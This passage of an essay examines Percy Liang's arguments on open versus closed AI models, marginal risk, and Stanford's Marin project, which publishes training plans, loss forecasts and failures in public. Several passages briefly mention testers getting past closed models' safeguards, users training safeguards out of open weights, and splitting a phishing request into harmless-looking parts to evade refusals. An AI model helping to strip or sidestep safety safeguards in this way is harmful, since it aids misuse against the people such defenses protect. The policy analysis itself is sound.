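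That October he returned to the subject in Unsupervised Learning's *Co-Founder of Together.AI Percy Liang on What’s Next in Research* (2024). According to an automated summary on tubegraph, he thought an academic project should either benefit from each new commercial model or be unaffected by it. He also expected AI agents to contribute new ideas to machine learning soon, and compared an agent that could run an experiment to a junior student. He was right about the direction, since AI now does a growing share of the leading labs' research. That makes part of his advice harder to follow, because a company can now run many small, inventive experiments. Impartial evaluation and the study of social effects look like safer choices for universities.

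### Together AI and Liang's commercial interest

Liang co-founded Together AI on the premise that computing power was the central bottleneck. He told No Priors that much of the world's supply sat idle, and he took inspiration from Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate proteins. Training a language model this way is harder because the machines must exchange huge amounts of data, and an ordinary connection can be a hundred times slower than one inside a data center. Ré and others had developed ways to compress the data and schedule the work. Under the plan, academics would contribute their machines and draw on the shared pool when they needed more, and businesses would pay to adapt and run open models.

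Together therefore earns more when there are good open models and when governments don't regulate them. Liang has argued for both. His interest in the company doesn't make his arguments wrong, and it was public. Air Street Press mentioned his link to Together in its introduction. Together can sell services for Llama whether or not Meta reveals its training data, so his complaint that Llama falls short of open source does little to help the company. His doubts about direct regulation of models match its interests much more closely.

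### Safety, and weights that nobody can recall

On No Priors, Liang said companies were closing their models because of safety concerns and the money they had invested. He thought the models of early 2023 might be fine to release openly, but future ones could be so capable that a free-for-all would need more careful thought.

The hosts also asked him about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Liang recalled that most researchers used to find the idea laughable. He had been in touch with people who worried about existential risk, but he saw things differently. The technology could have extreme social consequences, and he thought many problems were more immediate, such as unreliable systems. Still, foundation models had surprised him often enough that he tried to keep an open mind.

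By autumn 2024, Liang was telling Air Street Press that there was no trade-off between openness and safety, and that "openness is essential for safety". He argued that researchers had used Llama's weights for safety work they might not otherwise have done, and that people trusted open software such as Linux partly because anyone could inspect it. Closed models, he said, offered no real guarantee against misuse, because testers routinely got around their safeguards within hours.

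He also argued that openness spreads power. *Is the future of AI open or closed?*, an announcement he co-signed with Kapoor, Bommasani and others for a Princeton-Stanford workshop, warned that a closed path could concentrate power to a degree "never before seen in the history of capitalism". It also acknowledged that bad actors might find open models easier to misuse. Spreading power carries another risk. Liang had told Imbue that if everyone had a customized model, people might lose a shared sense of reality and become more polarized. Yet he told Air Street Press that one benefit of openness was that many more parties could customize models.

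The comparison with Linux doesn't hold when something goes wrong. Linux programmers can read the faulty line, correct it and send out an update that most users want. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and a person who downloaded them to do harm has no reason to install a safer version. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, ban a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this for copies people have already downloaded, and users can train the safeguards away. Easily broken safeguards are a reason to doubt closed models, but they don't show that the developer's other controls are worthless.

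Liang replies by appealing to marginal risk, the harm that an open model adds to what people could already do without it. *Making the Most of Open Source AI* (Zemlin, Baker and colleagues, 2024) includes highlights from a February 2024 panel where he accepted that someone could probably get Llama 2 to reveal dangerous information. But he argued that what matters is how much the model adds, since there were other ways to find that information. To cause harm, someone would still have to manufacture a weapon or spread a false story, and Liang suggested that regulation might do better to target those later steps.

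In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), he and his co-authors turned this idea into a procedure. An assessor specifies the threat, asks how serious it already is and how well existing defenses work, and then looks for evidence of the risk that open models add. They acknowledged that developers can't easily monitor open models, and concluded that existing research was not enough to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

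This is useful because many alarming demonstrations had never compared a model with a search engine. But Liang sometimes came close to treating a lack of evidence as evidence that the risk is low. He told Air Street Press that there was "little compelling evidence" of added risk for most kinds of misuse and that policy should follow the evidence. He added that people should keep monitoring, since this could change. But if the evidence changes after a release, nobody can take the weights back. Each open model also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so a series of releases could each add little risk while the total grows a great deal.

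He was less convincing about the most serious fears. He said that anyone who accepts the most catastrophic predictions shouldn't build models at all. But a person could consistently oppose building such models and still want fewer people to have copies if companies build them anyway.

On Unsupervised Learning, according to tubegraph, Liang put more weight on defense. He argued that making one model refuse harmful requests achieves little if a criminal can break the task into innocent parts, for instance by asking for a friendly personalized email instead of a phishing message. He wanted more investment in protections like spam filters and fraud detection, which work whichever model an attacker uses. He expected attempts to restrict access to fail because capable models were becoming cheaper and more widespread. He favored regulating finished products in fields such as finance and health care,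 and requiring developers of the underlying models to disclose more.

Events since then have supported his forecast about access more than his reassurance about risk. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only some months behind the best closed ones, so keeping a model closed gives limited time before an open one matches it. But models have also become far better at breaking into computer systems, the skill Cybench measures, and a judgment about Llama 2 is a poor guide to the risk a new release would add. A few months' delay may be valuable if defenders use it to find and fix the flaws first. Liang's own emphasis on defense is a reason to want that delay for the most capable models, even if every model eventually becomes open.

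## 2025 and 2026: Building a large model in public

Liang had spent years asking other developers to disclose more about their models. In 2024 he and David Hall, who led research engineering at Stanford HAI, began building their own models in a project called Marin. The project returned to the 2021 idea that Stanford could train a large language model, but now anyone could watch the work and join in.

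Marin's team announced the project in May 2025. The team practices open development, in which the plans, experiments and failures are public from the start and outsiders can contribute. Kilaru and Hall (2025) called this an "open lab" in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*. A developer can meet Liang's strict definition of open source without open development, by working in private and publishing the weights, code and data at the end.

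Two earlier projects, BLOOM and OLMo, had published training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, as the Chinese technology site Huxiu noted in *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Marin differs mainly in letting followers see the plan before a run starts and the results while the run could still fail.

### How an experiment works

Marin operates through GitHub, a website where programmers share code and review each other's changes. Someone with an idea for an experiment explains what they want to find out in an issue, a public discussion thread that stays up even if the experiment fails. They submit the code for the run, and others can question the design or ask for changes. After the code passes review, the run begins and anyone can follow it on live charts.

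*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a failure of this kind. The team had applied a new training method to the part of the model that turns each token, or fragment of text, into numbers. It looked fine at first. The largest spike in the gradient, which guides each adjustment to the weights, was about 6 times the median. When the team raised the learning rate by 20%, the largest spike was about 60 times the median, and with a 40% increase it was about 700 times. The team went back to an ordinary method for that part of the model. A reader who saw only the finished recipe could easily try the same method and lose an expensive training run.

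### Is it a better way of doing science?

Liang made the case for Marin on April 25, 2026, in *Marin: Open Development of Frontier AI*, a keynote at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. "As AI capabilities skyrocket, openness plummets," he wrote in the abstract (ICLR, 2026). He extended this criticism to open-weight models because the public knows little about how their developers train them. An undated TEDAI conference speaker page also lists a talk by Liang titled *A New Way to Build AI, Openly*.

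His boldest claim in the ICLR abstract was that Marin improves on preregistration, reproducibility and peer review. The claim is strongest for preregistration. Researchers in fields such as medicine often record their hypothesis and methods before collecting data, so that they can't quietly change the hypothesis to fit the results. Marin also publishes its code and shows results live, so outsiders can see whether the team kept to its plan.

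Marin publishes what another lab would need to reproduce a run, but hardly anyone can afford to reproduce the large ones. Outsiders can still rerun the small experiments and check the logs of the rest.

Marin's review process has an advantage over journal peer review, because critics can object before the team has used the computing time. But reviewers on GitHub choose themselves, whereas a journal editor looks for reviewers with no stake in the result. Substantial outside help also came slowly. In October 2026, 17 months after Marin was announced, the team released Snowball, a model with 67 billion parameters. According to Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, this was the first time that researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena, the nonprofit that now employs Marin's engineers, had contributed substantially. Two of the contributors Feuer named were at Berkeley and one was at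 a German supercomputing center.

### Predicting a model before training it

Marin's most distinctive practice is to publish a prediction before a large training run. The team usually predicts the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. They train a series of small models with increasing amounts of computation, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the size of the planned run.

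Researchers often fit such curves after a run, when they can choose one that suits the result. Publishing a dated prediction beforehand prevents this. In a May 2026 post, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, Liang explained that "we want to know it'll be good before we even start training". The team had predicted a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, roughly equivalent to choosing among 9.5 equally likely next tokens. The final loss was slightly lower than predicted.

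The first major test had been Delphi, a set of models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 arithmetic operations. From the smaller models, the team predicted the largest model's loss to within 0.2%, using 300 times less computation than the largest run, according to Friendli's *About Delphi*. The team also used Delphi to forecast scores on tests of general knowledge, programming and mathematics.

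| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Operations | Loss compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Delphi | 25 billion | 25 billion | 600 billion | about 1 × 10^23 | within 0.2% |
| Marin 129B | 129 billion | 16 billion | 1 trillion | about 1 × 10^23 | within 1% |
| Snowball | 67 billion | 2 billion | 10 trillion | about 1.2 × 10^23 | within 1% |

An error of 1% is larger than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If doubling the computation lowers the loss by 3%, a loss 1% higher than forecast is equivalent to losing about 20% of the computation, and a loss 0.2% higher is equivalent to losing about 4%. Delphi's forecast was therefore considerably more impressive than the two later ones, although those models had a more complicated design.

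Snowball came within 1% of its forecast target, but Feuer estimated that it was 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

The practice may also encourage caution. Dial explained that the team had evidence its earlier designs were stable, so a very different design would have needed a bigger advantage to be worth the risk. Liang had said on No Priors that he hoped the field would move beyond the transformer, but a lab that wants its forecasts to come true has a reason to leave that kind of experiment to others, at least in its largest runs.

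### From one engineer to a 535-billion-parameter model

Marin's first goal was to match Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a fully open-source model. It succeeded, equaling or beating Llama on 16 of 19 tests, as Hall (2026) recalled in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*. The next model had 32 billion parameters, and one person kept the training run going on most days, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

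According to Marin's retrospective, the loss in that run became unstable after about 70,000 steps, and the team had to change the model's architecture partway through. The team also found test questions in the training data and a fault in how it had shuffled the data. Hall wrote that by then they had "more or less exhausted" what one full-time person could do with borrowed equipment. In 2025 Marin joined Open Athena, which David Siegel, Jeff Hammerbacher and two others had founded to bring frontier AI to academia. The full-time staff grew from one to ten.

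In August 2026 the team began training a model with 535 billion parameters. It is a mixture of experts, which means that the model contains many small networks and sends each token through only a few of them. In most of its layers' work, each token uses 8 of 384 specialized networks and 2 shared ones, so only about 23 billion parameters are active at a time. A standard estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter per token:

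6 × (23 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

The original plan was for 18.75 trillion tokens, for which the simple formula gives about 2.6 × 10^24. This agrees well with the figure Huxiu reported, about 2.7 × 10^24, since the formula leaves out some of the work. By this estimate, the run took about 25 times as much computation as the 129-billion-parameter one.

The team first trained four smaller models, with 1.6 billion to 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1% of the computation planned for the full run. In these smaller runs, the team found abnormal gradients that might have ruined the full run, and added a correction.

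It also published a forecast for the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts many kinds of text. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave December 1 as the expected end of pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. The team finished on November 5, nearly four weeks early. Dial's chart of the run shows the loss at every logged step and marks when the team changed the data mix or the length of the texts.

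Finishing early doesn't show that the forecast was right, so the evidence for Marin's forecasting still comes from the smaller runs. The forecast for the large run is also a less exact test. Open Athena called it a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model during training. If the score is better than predicted, some of the difference will come from those improvements and some from error in the forecast. Outsiders can at least use the public record to try to separate the two.

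### Whose computers?

Marin trained its early models on chips donated by Google. The computing power for the 535-billion-parameter run came from the foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife, Lori. Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers use, so Huang benefits when more organizations train large models.

There is no sign that either donor told the team what to study, and open development would make such pressure easier to spot. But the gift shaped the model. The team received 768 Nvidia processors on July 15 and wanted the best model it could make by December. Dial wrote that the biggest influence on the architecture was how efficiently it would run on those machines. Every week, the team asked whether another week of tuning would do more good than starting at once.

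A greater danger is that the gifts will stop. Hall described the Huang grant as support for the coming year, and a lab can't plan a series of larger models on a single year's grant. Marin's history also complicates Liang's argument about what universities can contribute. Stanford could start the project, but Marin needed a private nonprofit to pay its engineers and a private foundation to supply its largest computer.

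Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supports Marin's goals. In *The World Is Something We Make*, Recht (2026) argued that an open model must have open weights, code, data and process. He knew of only two initiatives committed to this, Marin and AI2, and called them "heroic, but vastly under-resourced". He thought that plenty of people wanted to help and that the data problems were solvable, so the remaining obstacle was computing power. He proposed a huge collaboration to donate and share idle machines.

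Liang had a similar hope when he co-founded Together AI, but Marin's experience is discouraging. The team began the 32-billion-parameter run on chips that Google could reclaim at any time, and eventually moved to a stable set of machines. The 535-billion-parameter run used a single large cluster. Idle computers may be more useful for the many small experiments that come before a large run.

Nathan Lambert, who had criticized the Transparency Index in 2023, has a different solution. In the Interconnects post *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, he wrote that a conversation with Liang had helped convince him that a group of companies would eventually pay for a shared set of open models. He considered this the only stable long-term way to fund models near the frontier.

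A consortium would spread the cost, but each member would be paying for work that its competitors could use. With open development, members wouldn't even get a head start, since competitors could follow every experiment as it happened. Government money avoids this problem, but even Ai2's $152 million for open models and the computers to build them comes partly from Nvidia, with the rest from the US National Science Foundation, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026).

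### How far behind are open models?

How far open models trail closed ones depends on what "open" means. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones in September. A Hugging Face report that autumn estimated that they were two to five months behind, at a tenth of the cost, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*.

But Mozilla also examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. This supports Liang's complaint at ICLR that public knowledge of how to make models is far behind the frontier, even though downloadable models are close to it.

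Marin's own models are further back. Feuer judged Snowball to be about as good as GPT-OSS, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Snowball's average rank across the team's benchmarks was 8.13 and GPT-OSS's was 8.93 (lower is better), but only a difference above 4.14 would have been statistically significant. Snowball is small. The 535-billion-parameter model should do better, but it still needs post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

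The lack of public data hurts post-training most. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Feuer wrote that very little good data for this is public, and that other new labs buy it from brokers. Marin's team built its own system from open tools and trained more than 100 versions of Snowball. It published how it made each one, including the many that got worse on some tests.

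Pretraining data is more plentiful, but Marin depends on others for that too. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a collection drawn from 152 open datasets, but most of the text comes from a handful of open-source labs. If those labs stopped publishing data, Marin would have trouble finding enough new text for a larger model.

How much the distance matters depends on what the model is for. Dial argued that a model meant to be people's first choice is worth little unless it is the best, while a model built to approach the frontier loses value only gradually as its quality falls. Lambert, who takes a similar view, told Turing Post that open models would never catch up with closed ones but would be the engine of AI research for the next ten years.

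Recht thinks that innovations on small models now have no impact and that a fully open model as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would lead to many improvements. Liang's remark that small experiments only produce hypotheses suggests that Recht is partly right. A 535-billion-parameter model lets researchers test some of those hypotheses at a size that companies take seriously, even if it doesn't match their products.

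### Does public development spread dangerous know-how?

The dispute over open weights concerns what people can do with a finished model, but open development also lets them learn how to build one. Marin publishes its data mix, its training code, its solutions to problems that could ruin a large run, and ways to save money. Hall reported that the design of the 129-billion-parameter model was in theory 6.7 times as efficient as the earlier Delphi recipe, and 3.6 times in practice.

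For now, this probably adds little danger. A group that wanted to repeat the largest run would need hundreds of advanced processors for almost three months, and organizations with that much equipment can usually hire people who already know how to use it. They could also download a stronger model for free. But these arguments hold only while Marin is behind, and they weaken as it approaches Liang's goal of making it a platform for frontier AI.

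Lambert has responded to a related fear, prompted by Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that many attackers would soon have an open-weight model equally good at hacking. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he recalled similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, both of which passed. He also objected to the assumption that open models would always lag closed ones by the same amount.

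The earlier false alarms are weak evidence about a model with much greater abilities. Lambert is right that the distance could change, but it could shrink. In Mozilla's analysis, the length of the tasks that open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, takes the danger more seriously but reaches a conclusion close to Liang's. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepted that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but he opposed letting a handful of companies decide who can work at the frontier. He called for a well-funded research commons, but not for "openness at all costs".

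That qualification matters for Marin because its team publishes the recipe before anyone can test the finished model. A company that plans to release a model's weights can test the model first and change its mind. Marin's team could still withhold the weights. It already registers predictions, so before a run it could also register the dangerous abilities it would test for and the scores at which it would stop publishing checkpoints. Outsiders could then hold it to that commitment as they do to its forecasts.
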